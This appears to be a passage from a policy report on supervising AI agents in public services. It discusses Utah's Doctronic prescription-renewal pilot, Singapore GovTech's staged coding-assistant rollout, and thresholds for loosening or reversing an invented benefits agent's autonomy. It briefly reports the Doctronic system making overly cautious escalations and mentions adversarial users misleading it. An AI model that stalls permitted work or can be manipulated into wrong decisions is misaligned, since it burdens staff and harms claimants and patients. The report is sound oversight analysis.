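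Not all of those six were errors. The first physician had asked for more information, and a second physician usually considered the request unnecessary. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had objected, so this check could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also send the second physician some of the renewals the first had approved. All these figures come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

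Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. He may well be right, but the 91% figure applies to the system before any such change, so the company would need to measure wrong renewals again after loosening it.

The evidence is also accumulating slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians are supposed to check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the AI handles that group with less supervision, so at most two groups could have reached that number. Counting each group separately is sensible, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of how well the AI handles asthma inhalers.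 Even so, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

Accounts of what comes next differ. Fortune (2026) reported a company plan to check a random 10% of renewals after the first 250. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a second phase in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, with random sampling only in the third. It requires "consistent safety" before the pilot leaves phase one, but doesn't say what error rate would qualify. Reviewers do grade each disagreement between the AI and a clinician by medical risk, which is better than counting trivial and dangerous differences equally. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that by about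 April, all the reported disagreements ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, but has since set up a joint working group with the board. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had complained that nobody consulted it. It also warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewer who looks at one renewal at a time could approve each of them and never notice. A claimant in the benefits office could likewise be underpaid year after year without a reviewer noticing, so some reviews should cover the claimant's whole history.

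### GovTech's phased rollout

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) also widened its use of agents in stages, but it varied who could use them and what they could access. IMDA describes how GovTech introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only GovTech staff could use them, only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data, and without connections to outside tools.

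During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested its safeguards with simulated attacks. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends the assistants to developers in other agencies and then to contractors. Approved outside tools follow a similar path. GovTech found that constant approval requests were tiring its developers, so it let them run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes do little damage. Some commands then no longer needed approval.

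These assistants write software and do not decide anyone's benefit, and the case study gives no error rates. A benefits office could still borrow the approach. It could start with single pensioners whose only income is a state pension, and add households with several earners after it had learned from the simpler cases.

### Deciding to loosen

Much recent guidance recommends that an organisation start with close approval of an agent's actions and relax it as the agent proves reliable. In the invented office, this can apply only to the 300 escalated cases that no rule reserves for an official.

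To decide whether to loosen escalation, the office needs to know how the agent would have done on the 300 escalated cases. The random sample of settled renewals can't show this, because the escalated cases differ from the settled ones. The log contains the agent's proposal for each escalated case, but officials who saw the proposal may have copied it, so someone should decide the cases again without seeing it.

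Suppose the office does this for three months of cases, 900 in all, and finds that 45 proposals were wrong. That is 5%, above the 3% at which the cost rule makes reviewing an ordinary renewal worthwhile, so the escalations should continue. But suppose 300 of the 900 cases reached an official only because the same address was written differently in two records, and the agent was wrong in one of those 300. The upper bound on the error rate for that group is about 1.6%, below the 3% threshold, so the office could reasonably let the agent settle such cases. This would save about 25 hours a month.

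If staff search 20 groups of cases for one with few errors, one may look safe by luck alone. They should check that the group they choose still has few errors over the next few months' cases before changing anything.

The office should also write down its conditions for loosening escalation before it sees the results, including the sample size, the highest acceptable error rate and who decides. Otherwise a manager with a long queue may accept whatever error rate the agent achieved. Utah's agreement with Nolla partly guards against this by requiring written approval, signed by all parties, for any change to the agreed plan.

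### What should reverse a loosening?

A new model should prompt a fresh review, because the earlier test results came from the old one. IMDA lists other reasons for a review, such as changes to tools, rules or the kind of work, and signs of worse performance. It suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy. Agencies should be careful about which prompt changes they treat as small, since a few words can change how an agent reads thousands of letters.

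The office needs a numerical threshold for worse performance. Suppose appeals normally overturn four of the agent's renewals a month. By chance alone, nine or more would be overturned in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. Nine in a month would therefore be a good trigger for returning to the previous stage while someone investigates. The office should also return to that stage after a single serious error, such as a letter that reveals a hidden address, or after a marked fall in the share of planted errors that officials catch, because the agent's escalations are then less useful than the office assumed.

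Tightening should be quicker than loosening. If appeals take three months, the agent will have settled another 24,600 renewals before the first reversals arrive.

Tightening the threshold again also requires staff. If the office loosened its threshold and then gave up one of its five posts, a return to 1,800 escalations would put the remaining four officials at 94% load, close to the point where waiting times climb steeply. The office should keep the post at least until the looser threshold has lasted through a change of model or policy.

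### Rare cases

Critics of earned autonomy can object that good performance on past cases may not predict performance on rare ones. Suppose one settled renewal a month involves a claimant who has fled a violent partner, and the agent always handles these cases wrongly. A monthly sample of 300 has less than a 4% chance of including that month's case. After 18 monthly samples, the chance that the office had never seen such a case would still be about even.

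Circumstances also change. If a large factory closes, hundreds of claimants may report redundancy pay in the same month, even though the earlier samples contained hardly any such cases. People may also learn to exploit the agent, and a record built on honest requests does not measure how well it withstands this. An outside test of Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses against users who deliberately tried to mislead it, although the state judged the risk to typical users limited.

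Experienced officials can write test cases for rare situations they have met, and staff can run them through every new version of the agent. These tests catch only problems somebody has thought of, so the office also has to rely on limits that do not depend on the agent's record, such as daily caps, delayed payments and the ban on ending benefits. A good record is a reasonable basis for loosening the escalation rules where an error would be small and the office could correct it. A few hundred correct decisions are not enough to justify loosening them where one wrong decision could make a family lose its home.
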